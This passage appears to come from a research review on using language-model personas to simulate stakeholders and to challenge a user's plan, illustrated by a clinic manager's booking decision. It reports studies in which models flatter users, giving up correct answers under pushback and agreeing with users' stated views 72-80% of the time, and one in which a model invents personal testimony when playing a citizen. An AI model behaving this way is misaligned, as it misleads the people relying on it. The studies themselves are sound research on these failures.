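A simulation can therefore match real stakeholders' average answer, the spread of their answers or their arguments, and getting one right doesn't guarantee the others. The arguments matter most to the manager, because she wants to change the plan to meet people's objections, not predict a survey result.

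### Getting the average right

*Greener Than Humans?* compares 31 models' answers to survey questions with those of a representative sample of 2,552 people in Germany. Each model received two scores from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern about the environment and one for how it thinks about environmental issues. When given no role, 19 of the models scored above the German average on both. A model's answers therefore often have to shift further to represent a sceptic than to represent an environmentalist.

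The researchers then gave some of the models eleven identities. Six were professional roles, such as a chief financial officer or a campaigner for an environmental organisation. The other five were types of people that the survey had identified from their answers: the committed, the individually sustainable, the ambivalent, the populist opposition and the neoliberal opposition. The survey provides real average scores for each type, so the researchers could measure how far a simulation was from the people it represented:

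distance = √((simulated concern − real concern)² + (simulated thinking − real thinking)²).

If a real group averages 4 and 5, and its simulation scores 6 and 7, the distance between them is √8, or about 2.8. The roles shifted the models' answers, but the survey has no scores for professional roles such as financial officers or campaigners. The researchers could therefore measure how far those personas moved a model's answers, but not whether the answers moved closer to what such people think.

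A model could do well on the accuracy test for the five types just by being sycophantic, because the prompts described the user ("I am a committed environmentalist") instead of giving the model a role.

Some errors show up without any survey. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how much harm various claims could do to particular groups. The models answered as a man, as a woman and from a neutral or average point of view. The average should lie between the two groups' ratings:

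average = q × men's rating + (1 − q) × women's rating, with q between 0 and 1.

If men rate a claim 2 and women rate it 4, the average must be between 2 and 4. Mistral Large's average ratings fell outside the possible range on all four divisive topics with each of the four wordings the researchers used, and the other models' averages did so on at least some topics.

The models also made opposite mistakes about how much men and women differ. On claims about abortion, the gap in the human ratings was about 0.95 points, going by the differences Neumann and colleagues report. Given the same instruction, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 simulated a gap of 2.09 points, while GPT-4 simulated one of 0.07. These models are now old, but the tests are cheap enough to repeat on new ones.

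### Flattening, misportrayal and caricature

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examined how much answers vary within a group. The study covered 16 demographic identities in the United States and had 3,200 participants, who answered open questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Some participants spoke for their own group and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of each group, 100 times per question.

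On almost every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real group members, which the researchers call flattening. When they sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of them in 100 attempts. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One real participant, by contrast, wrote that he uses both "he" and "they".

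Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training, which rewards the most likely continuation of a text rather than the full range of plausible ones. Making GPT-4's output more random produced gibberish before it made the answers as varied in meaning as the human ones.

They also found misportrayal, in which a simulated member of a group resembles an outsider's imitation more than a real member. For the question about life in America, they tested four models on six measures, making 24 comparisons for each group. The simulated person with impaired vision was significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of them, and the simulated non-binary person in 16. When asked about immigration, GPT-4's simulated person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect varied between groups and didn't appear in narrower tasks, such as judging whether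 a message was offensive.

Online text rarely identifies its author's background, and text that names a group is often written by outsiders. The clinic's simulated patient could likewise reflect outsiders' views, because much of a model's training text about people without internet access must come from people who have it.

A related failure is caricature, which Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define in *CoMPosT* as a simulation that differs recognisably from an ordinary person's reply and exaggerates what sets the persona apart. When GPT-4 played a non-binary person discussing computers and electronics, for instance, it talked about identity and activism instead of the topic.

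To measure the exaggeration, they place replies on an axis that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and rescale the position:

exaggeration = (reply − ordinary person's reply) / (persona's reply with no topic − ordinary person's reply).

A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that it talks as it would with no topic. A patient persona that complains about digital exclusion when the manager asks about parking would score close to 1. GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated people from political or marginalised groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. This is a reason to ask the patient persona about specific parts of the plan rather than about modern healthcare in general.

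The manager can't rely on her sense of whether a persona is realistic. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research in which people more readily believed stereotypes about groups they had less contact with. She is therefore most likely to accept a caricature of the patients she knows least.

### Comparing simulated arguments with real ones

The largest test of arguments uses public comments on United States federal regulations, in which real stakeholders write down their objections. Before an agency changes a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and built a benchmark, DOCKETBench, from 558 rulemakings in which real commenters made 43,371 distinct claims about particular provisions.

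Each of five models received a draft rule and predicted what the public would say about it, once without a persona and once as each of seven stakeholders: an industry group, a labour union, an advocacy organisation, an expert organisation, a state or local government agency, a law firm and an individual citizen. Each persona's description was only a few sentences long. The model playing the union, for example, was told to focus on matters such as worker safety and job protection and to cite experience on the job. The researchers then pooled the seven personas' claims.

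For each simulated claim, a program found up to three real claims about the same draft that were closest in meaning. GPT-4o mini judged whether each pair made the same point, related points, different points or opposing points. Only the same point counted as a match:

claim precision = simulated claims that match a real one / all simulated claims

claim recall = real claims that match a simulated one / all real claims.

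The table shows the results for four of the models, averaged over the rulemakings, along with the total number of claims each model wrote.

| Model | Claims written: no persona | Claims written: personas | Precision: no persona | Precision: personas | Recall: no persona | Recall: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14,584 | 55,358 | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 26,139 | 84,490 | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
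| GPT-5 | 29,183 | 92,485 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30,112 | 16,653 | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

Without a persona, the fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 22.1% precision and 35.1% recall. Precision stayed between 18% and 33% throughout, and personas raised it by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Personas raised recall by 12 to 27 points, but three of the four models in the table also wrote more than three times as many claims with them. A longer list is likely to include more of what real people said. The program also compares each simulated claim with up to three real ones, so a longer list can bring more real claims into the comparison.

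Llama 3.3 70B is an exception. With personas, it wrote about half as many claims, yet its recall rose by 12 points. Of the provisions it commented on, 83% had drawn a real comment, up from 71% without personas. The personas therefore seem to have helped this model in some way other than by adding claims.

Some of the 80% of claims that counted against precision may still have been good, since between 55% and 63% of each model's claims were on the topic of a real comment but made a point that no commenter had made. It is also hard to say how low a precision of 20% is, because Spangher and colleagues measured how often real commenters agreed with one another, but not what share of one person's claims anyone else had made.

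### The same voice with different reasons

The models were much better at imitating how people write than what they say. Depending on the model and prompt, 72% to 82% of the ways simulated comments framed an argument also appeared in real comments, as did 65% to 80% of their stylistic features. A simulated comment can therefore sound like a union's but leave out the points the union wanted to make.

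The researchers also compared what claims asked for and what kind of argument they made. These figures are for GPT-5 mini without a persona.

| Share of claims that | GPT-5 mini | Real commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested modifying the rule | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposed it outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supported it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argued about procedure or clarity | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Appealed to values such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
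| Argued from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Real commenters were about six times as likely as simulated ones to oppose a provision outright and about seven times as likely to argue from experience. If the same pattern held at the clinic, a real patient might tell the manager to keep the phones, while a simulated one might ask for clearer instructions on the booking page. The manager could then clarify the instructions without solving the real patient's problem.

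Spangher and colleagues report that the models still emphasized procedure and preferred modification when they had personas. A model with a persona can write as if from experience, but it has to invent that experience. When GPT-5 mini played an individual citizen commenting on renewable fuel, it described friends and cousins taking second jobs or leaving town. Prompting for more personal testimony might bring the last row of the table closer to the human figure but make the comments less truthful.

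The models' comments were also spread too evenly. They covered 78% to 99% of the provisions in a rulemaking, while people's comments covered 46% and concentrated on a few of those. GPT-5 mini wrote around 46 claims per rulemaking, whether the public had made three claims or more than 12,000. Similarly, a simulated patient's list of concerns may not show which one would make a real patient leave the clinic.

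### Whose side the models took

Spangher and colleagues judged whose side a model took from only the pairs of claims that made either the same point or opposing points. Agreement is the share of those pairs that made the same point. The figures for the personas again pool all seven.

| | Labour unions: no persona | Labour unions: personas | All groups: no persona | All groups: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
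| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 43% | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 47% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 56% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 44% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 36% | 53% | 44% |

All five models agreed with unions less than with commenters overall, both with and without personas. In most cases, they agreed most with government bodies. The models agreed less with unions partly because three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, and the models sided with safety arguments less often than with procedural or economic ones. Adjusting for this removed about half the gap. The models were also less consistent about unions, arguing both for and against the same point in 33% of cases, compared with 17% for other groups.

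The prompt without a persona may have contributed, because it listed industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts for the model to consider, but not unions. However, it also left out government bodies, and the models readily agreed with those.

The paper is inconsistent about whether this amounts to a bias against unions. In the main text it concludes that models agree with unions even less than other commenters do, but in an appendix it concludes that they are no more opposed to unions than other people are. The appendix's conclusion is more cautious. Real commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time and with unions 67% of the time, but the second figure is based on only six pairs. The problem for a panel is the same either way, because a union persona should give the union's position even if most people reject it.

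Another analysis also found that the personas barely improved the arguments. If playing a union helped a model find unions' real claims, then the claims it shared with real commenters should have come mostly from unions. Across the personas, shared claims came from the persona's own group 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, barely more than the 1.03 to 1.07 times for other groups. The persona had a much larger effect on stance. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76% of the time when it played a government agency and 51% when it played an individual citizen.

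### How much weight DOCKETBench can bear

Language models did most of the labelling in DOCKETBench. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the real claims and GPT-4o mini compared them with the simulated ones, but both were also among the models tested. In a blind check of 52 pairs, a person agreed with GPT-4o mini on 86.5%. Its "opposing" label is less reliable, since four other models confirmed only 18% to 33% of those labels and usually called the claims related instead. The exact agreement rates are therefore uncertain, though agreement with unions was still lower when two other models did the judging.

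The human check of the whole pipeline was also smaller than the main text suggests. The appendix describes one annotator who checked at most ten labels for each of the eleven steps and could see the model's answer, while the main text describes human annotators validating 50 labels per step.

The results may not apply fully to current models or to the clinic. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, came out in August 2025 and ran with little reasoning. Each persona had one short prompt, and Spangher and colleagues say their results don't show what models could do with better ones. They also suspect that the legal language of draft rules makes a model favor the arguments of lawyers and officials, though they didn't test this. If they are right, simulated patients might be more realistic when responding to a plan written in plain language.

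### Whether backstories and interviews help

There is mixed evidence that telling the model more about the person it simulates makes its answers more realistic. Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which a demographic backstory brought simulated opinions close to a group's real ones, and others in which it didn't, especially for minorities and people outside the West. Backstories also reduced the variety of opinion within groups, and success on one topic didn't reliably carry over to others.

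Giving a simulated person a backstory may make its answers more varied without making them more like a real person's. Wang and colleagues gave models random personas of at least five sentences, with details such as a cat named George and a favourite meal. In three of the four models, these personas produced the widest range of answers, wider than the range from personas defined by race, gender or age. But the researchers compared the answers only with those of other simulated people, not with real people's.

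Interviews are more promising in principle because they contain what someone said. Wang and colleagues mention interview transcripts as an alternative to demographic labels but didn't test them. DOCKETBench offers some indirect support. When GPT-5 could draw on evidence extracted from real comments on other rules, its precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, a larger gain than personas gave it. But its recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%, and the same evidence raised GPT-5 mini's precision by less than two percentage points. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information rather than instructions.

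This suggests that the manager could put real material in the simulated patient's brief, such as notes from recent phone calls with names removed. A persona built from one patient's interview would still represent only that patient. If she interviews a woman who can't afford internet access, the simulation won't cover the problems of a man who can't read the booking page.

### Can a simulation speak for anyone?

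Even if simulated patients gave the same average opinion, spread of opinions and arguments as real patients, some people would still object to using them as substitutes, because nobody appointed them to speak for patients. Real patients can refuse to take part, correct a misunderstanding, bargain, or complain if the manager breaks a promise, and a simulation can't do any of this for them.

Wang and colleagues connect the objection to a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalised people. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of working with blind people. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pushed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves preferred accommodation and less stigma. The outsiders were often wrong, and they also took marginalised people's place in the discussion. Better models could fix the errors and still leave those people out.

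Neuman (2026) suggests in *Justice After Identity* that a model might approach a kind of impartiality that people can't reach, because it contains representations of many human identities without having one of its own. He also acknowledges that a model has no direct experience of hunger, dependency or discrimination. Even if he is right, his argument supports using a model to weigh competing interests fairly, but it doesn't give the model authority to say what a particular patient wants.

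The more practical worry is that people will consult simulated stakeholders instead of real ones. Simulating ten patients takes the manager almost no effort, while consulting ten real ones takes several afternoons. Wang and colleagues quote Geddes's warning that when prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves will "feel increasingly costly". The manager might also tell her board that she has considered patients' views when no patient has expressed any.

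Defenders of simulation can reply that it doesn't have to replace anyone. Wang and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to supplement human participants, for example in a pilot study or where the material would distress them. A simulated panel could show the manager that her plan might affect people who need an interpreter, whom she hadn't thought of contacting. The persona doesn't have to portray these people accurately to lead her to them.

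This reply is convincing only if she then contacts them. She could make that more likely by setting aside time for the real conversations before she runs the simulation. For a small decision, such as the wording of a reminder message, she may never have planned to consult anyone, so the simulation doesn't replace a real conversation. Closing the phone line could leave some patients without access to care, so the case for asking them directly is much stronger.

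### How to check a panel against real people

The easiest checks need no participants. The manager can use one from Neumann and colleagues by asking for the views of a patient who books by phone, one who books online and an average patient, then seeing whether the average lies between the other two. She can also include a question on which all patients should agree, such as whether the clinic should answer emergencies first, and one on which they should differ. No model that Neumann and colleagues tested passed all their checks. GPT-4, for example, correctly simulated no gap between men and women on claims such as "A circle is round", but it also simulated almost no gap on abortion. A panel needs to pass such checks before it is compared with real patients, but passing them doesn't replace that comparison.

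She should ask real people the same neutral question before they see any simulated answers, which might influence them. An online survey would exclude the patients she most needs to hear from, so the receptionist could ask callers and people at the front desk.

Suppose the simulated patients make 12 distinct claims and ten real patients make 15, with 5 in common. Claim precision is 5/12, or 42%, and claim recall is 5/15, or 33%. With so few people, these percentages are rough, and the lists of claims are more useful. The ten claims that only real patients made deserve attention first. For example, several patients might call because the receptionist knows which doctor they trust, a reason no persona mentioned. Of the seven claims that only the simulated patients made, the manager can keep those she can verify, such as a gap in the booking company's contract, and drop those that only describe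 how patients supposedly feel.

A small sample will miss uncommon problems. If a share p of patients has a certain problem and would mention it, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen patients brings it up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem affects 10% of patients, a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one affected patient, and a sample of twenty has an 88% chance. If it affects 2%, a sample of ten has only an 18% chance. The simulation can suggest which uncommon groups to look for, so the manager can approach a few of their members directly instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

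To learn about spread, she has to ask each person how much the problem matters and whether it would make them miss an appointment. She can also read the simulated claims to patients and ask which are true of them, but some people will agree out of politeness. Including a claim that is almost certainly false, such as "I want to book by fax", would give her an idea of how often that happens.

If she puts interviews into the personas' briefs, she should keep some back for the comparison. With ten interviews, she might use five to write the briefs and check whether the personas' answers match what the other five patients said. Comparing the answers with the interviews used in the briefs would mainly test whether the model can repeat its brief.

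A good result may also not hold after the model is updated. When GPT-3.5 was asked to answer as a man, its harm ratings for claims about Black Americans rose by 2.05 points between the June and November 2023 versions, although the prompt was the same. The manager should therefore repeat at least the easy checks when the model changes. In her notes she should write "the simulated patient objected" rather than "patients object", so that later readers don't mistake the panel for a consultation.

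## Do users judge better when personas contradict them?

Even a simulated patient that raises the same objections as real patients is useful only if the clinic manager judges better after hearing them. Suppose she believes that 10% of her patients can't book online, when the true figure is 30%. Her estimate becomes more accurate if the persona persuades her to raise it to 25%, but if she raises it to 60%, it has changed more and is further from the truth than before. She might also keep her estimate but reflect on where it came from, or just enjoy the conversation. Researchers have measured accuracy, change of belief, reflection and how much users like the conversation, but seldom all in the same experiment.

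How much people like advice is a poor guide to its other effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people talked to either a person or a model about a decision that involved helping others. They preferred the model's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did when the decision had real incentives.

### People liked the more accurate persona less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three personas they wrote for it. The objective persona judged claims on their merits and held its position unless the user gave it a new reason to reconsider. The mildly sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic one never told users they were wrong.

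They first tested the personas with a simulated user that repeatedly challenged the model's answers to questions about common misconceptions. Then 200 people in the United States talked with one of the personas about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Another 198 people wrote two emails of complaint and revised them using a persona's feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the emails from 0 to 5, with no indication of which persona had given the feedback.

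| Persona | Correct answers after challenges | Discussions that changed an opinion | Discussions that strengthened an opinion | Discussions that lowered confidence | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

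All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on academic questions where no user expressed an opinion, so the differences in the first column come from giving in to users' opinions rather than from differences in knowledge.

Participants in the discussions nevertheless gave the objective persona the lowest ratings. On average, they rated it 3.66 out of 5 for treating their viewpoint respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona. They were also less satisfied with it than with the default model (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26).

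These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants discussed matters of opinion and had little chance to see the objective persona get a fact right or another persona get one wrong. Tone may also explain part of the gap, since the objective prompt told the model to skip unnecessary praise while the sycophantic prompts told it to be warm. A warm persona that kept its position when users disagreed might have earned better ratings.

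Naveed and Fain didn't ask whether participants noticed the sycophancy. Neither sycophantic persona's ratings differed significantly from the default model's, which suggests that people either missed the sycophancy or didn't mind it. But the default model was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three tests of opinion.

Contradiction didn't make people change their opinions more often, but it may have made them less sure. The odds of losing confidence were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the default model. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 13.6, and the overall difference between the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The questions had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether participants had been too confident before.

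The objective persona also moved people further towards disagreeing with the statements than the default model did. All three statements proposed changes, so a model that looks for flaws may have mostly found reasons against them. The clinic manager's plan is also a change, and a critical persona could make her too attached to the existing phone line.

In the writing task, the objective persona led people to add about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. Most participants described their English as advanced, so they may have had little need for criticism.

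People sometimes like hearing other perspectives. In *ConSearcher* (2026), 27 participants searched online communities for help with tasks such as planning a trip to Japan or deciding whether to do a PhD. They rated the search as more engaging and informative when they could talk to personas based on community members than when they used either of two other systems. But these personas mainly offered information, which is easier to welcome than an objection to one's own plan, and the ratings don't show whether participants made better decisions.

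### Two opposed advisers did better than one

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy directly in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less effectively than surgical masks.

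Participants first gave an answer and said how confident they were. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds while the participant asked questions. In another 448 sessions, one copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Each copy had sources to cite. Participants then answered again.

The single adviser sometimes supported the participant's first answer and sometimes opposed it, which makes three situations to compare.

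| Advisers | First answers correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| One, supporting the first answer | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| One, opposing the first answer | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| Two, on opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |

Accuracy fell in the second row, which comes close to testing a lone devil's advocate. Disagreement persuaded many participants, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that it often triggered resistance. In their data, 74.7% of participants corrected a wrong answer when the opposing adviser was right, and 50.7% abandoned a correct answer when the adviser was wrong. Since most participants had started out right, more were misled than corrected.

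If *a* is the share of first answers that are correct, these rates give

final accuracy = 0.493*a* + 0.747(1 − *a*).

By this calculation, a persona that always contradicts the user would make her more accurate only if she was initially right less than about 60% of the time. A user who was initially right 80% of the time would end up right only 54% of the time. The calculation assumes that she changes her mind as readily as these participants did, and someone who knows the subject well may not.

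Debate helped mainly by protecting correct answers. Among participants who were initially right and highly confident, 13.1% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after hearing one adviser. Among those who were initially right but had low confidence, 11.8% switched after a debate and 40.7% after hearing one adviser. Debate didn't correct wrong answers significantly more often than a single adviser at any level of confidence.

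Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points, whereas a single adviser lowered the mainstream group's by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was therefore 15.2 points for the mainstream group, while its 4.7-point advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant. The sceptics started the debate sessions with nearly the same accuracy as the mainstream group, 62% against 64%, so the experiment doesn't show that debate can help people whose beliefs have made their judgments much less accurate.

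Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after single advisers. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so participants were still far from well calibrated after a debate.

The experiment did not include an ordinary assistant that tried to give the right answer. It therefore shows that debate is better than one adviser arguing for an arbitrary side, but not whether it is better than asking a good model directly.

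### Debaters are not stakeholders

In these debates, the researchers assigned each debater a side, and one side was always right. But the patient and the receptionist can both be right about what they need, so the manager may have to change the plan instead of choosing between them. The experiment is therefore a better guide to factual disputes, such as whether the booking company may keep patient data abroad.

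It does suggest one useful change to the clinic panel. Every debate included someone who defended the participant's first answer, but a panel of critics may leave the manager's plan undefended. She could add a patient who works during the clinic's phone hours and would benefit from booking online at night. If the plan is good, that patient gives her a reason not to abandon it at the first strong objection.

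Whoever sets up the personas should also fix each one's side in advance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) let models choose which side of a subjective question to argue, then introduced a judge persona with the opposite view. The models became significantly more likely to switch sides. A persona that can choose its side may therefore choose the manager's if it is given her view.

### Debate and confirmation bias

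Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a debate between several personas reduces this bias more than a simpler system that retrieves evidence for and against a claim. Each participant explored four controversial topics with each system. An eye tracker recorded how much attention participants paid to text that agreed or disagreed with their views, and they reported their opinions before and after each topic.

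The debate didn't significantly increase attention to opposing views or change opinions more than the retrieved evidence did. The attention result may not count against the debate. Participants' comments suggest that people may have needed less time to read the opposing side because the debate was conversational and contained less information.

The debate system did seem to help people who were especially prone to confirmation bias, weakening their general tendency to look less at opposing views. But it became less effective at drawing attention to those views as participants' familiarity with the topic increased. Participants who knew the topic well said they became more selective when later rounds offered little of value. A clinic manager who has run a front desk for years may similarly stop reading if the personas only tell her what she already knows.

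The manager could therefore reasonably use a plain list of points for and against her plan instead of a panel, particularly if she is already open to criticism. Shi and colleagues did not compare either system with an ordinary assistant, so both may still be better than a single agreeable reply.

### Advisers for moral questions

Some designers want a model to help users think through a moral question without steering them to an answer. This makes success hard to measure, because the aim is neither a correct answer nor a change of opinion.

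*Staying with the Uncertainty* (Greco, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three kinds of moral adviser: one multiplies perspectives, one keeps the tension between values open, and one encourages reflection on the process of deciding. The study compared these with default, persuasive and sycophantic advisers in conversations about ethical dilemmas. The users were also language models, which completed questionnaires before and after each conversation.

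The results therefore don't show how the advisers affect people. Greco and colleagues found that no single model was best at playing the user, so the choice of model for that role could affect the outcome. Simulated users can also judge differently from the people they imitate. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same debates as their human participants while playing each participant, using their demographics and beliefs. It matched the real person's verdict in 66.1% of cases, slightly less than the 67.9% it achieved with no persona, and it was more accurate than the participants.

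A persona meant to give moral advice also needs more detail than the name of a theory. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a tool for ethics classes, found that instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague or complicated replies. The tool therefore represented care ethics with a social-welfare student who had volunteered in the community, and deontology, the ethics of duty, with a philosophy student who had a background in political science. Pilot participants eventually found the personas distinct and representative, but this does not show whether the participants themselves reasoned better.

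CONSIDER is a University of Oxford prototype for disagreements about subjects such as abortion, immigration and war. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) base it on John Stuart Mill's argument that a view people reject may be true or partly true, or may at least help them understand their own view better. Users can benefit in any of these ways without changing sides.

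The user chooses a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. A model then asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to correct. A second model uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, including the opponent's core values, claims, firm commitments and main reason for rejecting her view. A third model argues from that profile. Afterwards, other models analyse where the two sides agreed and disagreed, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

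Writing the profile before the argument begins is meant to stop the opponent from drifting towards the user's position. However, the profile is based on the user's opinion, so it isn't independent of the user the way a persona in a separate context is. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues haven't yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies users' values. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar and identified risks, including that users might treat the conversation as a contest, become distressed or come to prefer arguing with a model to arguing with people. The seminar didn't establish how often any of these happens.

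### When the user dismisses the objection as role-play

Researchers have seen people in groups dismiss what an AI says. A senior participant in Lee and colleagues' experiment ignored an objection because it came from an AI, and some of Fulay and Roy's students rejected personas that seemed too self-interested. But dismissal is far from universal, since Rahman and colleagues' participants often took a lone AI adviser too seriously.

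The best reply is to give the manager something she can check, such as a count of last week's phone bookings. The panel could also show her each objection without naming the persona, and ask her to write an answer before revealing the source. This might stop her from judging the objection by which persona raised it, though nobody seems to have tested this with personas.

### When the user chooses only congenial personas

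There is good evidence that people look for agreement when they talk to a model. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), participants searched for information on a topic using web search or one of two conversational systems. On average, 1.5% of queries in web search fit what the participant already believed, compared with 15% to 16% in the conversational systems. Showing references made no difference.

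That experiment concerned questions rather than personas. People would probably choose personas the same way, especially given how poorly Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective one, but these experiments didn't let participants choose between friendly and critical personas.

CONSIDER avoids the problem by letting the user choose the topic but not the opponent. A clinic panel could do the same by including at least one persona that the manager can't remove. The panel should also answer neutral questions before she asks her own.

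### When invented opposition looks like real controversy

A persona that argues well for a weak position can make a settled question look open, a problem known as false balance. If the manager asks whether patients with chest pain need urgent care, she needs a clear answer, and a devil's advocate arguing that they don't would make the matter seem disputed.

Debate can mislead people. After Rahman and colleagues' debates, between 12% and 20% of participants who had first answered correctly switched to the false claim, depending on how confident they had been. We don't know whether they switched because they thought experts disagreed or because they found the argument convincing. Debate still improved accuracy overall, because more people moved towards the truth than away from it.

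A panel should therefore settle what it can before its personas argue. CONSIDER instructs its opponent to separate disputes about facts from conflicts of values, and the manager's panel could do the same. For factual disputes, it should show the evidence and its strength, without giving each side equal time. Where interests conflict, it should label the opposition as simulated so that the manager doesn't mistake it for a real division among her patients.

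### When the user is worn down

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to a confident model. The rating alone doesn't show which. The same ambiguity applies to the participants who abandoned correct answers after three rounds with an opposing adviser.

None of these experiments clearly shows that persistent personas wear users down. Naveed and Fain's participants had about as many exchanges with the objective persona as with the others, so they didn't seem to cut those conversations short, but the discussions averaged only three or four exchanges. The selective reading that Shi and colleagues describe is a sign that users were losing interest rather than giving in.

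Persistent opposition could also make people defend their views more strongly. Naveed and Fain's figures show no sign of this. Opinions strengthened in 19% of discussions with the objective persona and 28% of those with the default model. However, their topics were fairly mild, and people may respond differently when an argument threatens their identity.

The manager can guard against both by limiting each persona to one objection and one reply. If she changes the plan, she should write down which fact or need persuaded her and reread it the next day. If she can't explain why she gave up the phone line, she should look at the evidence again before telling her patients.
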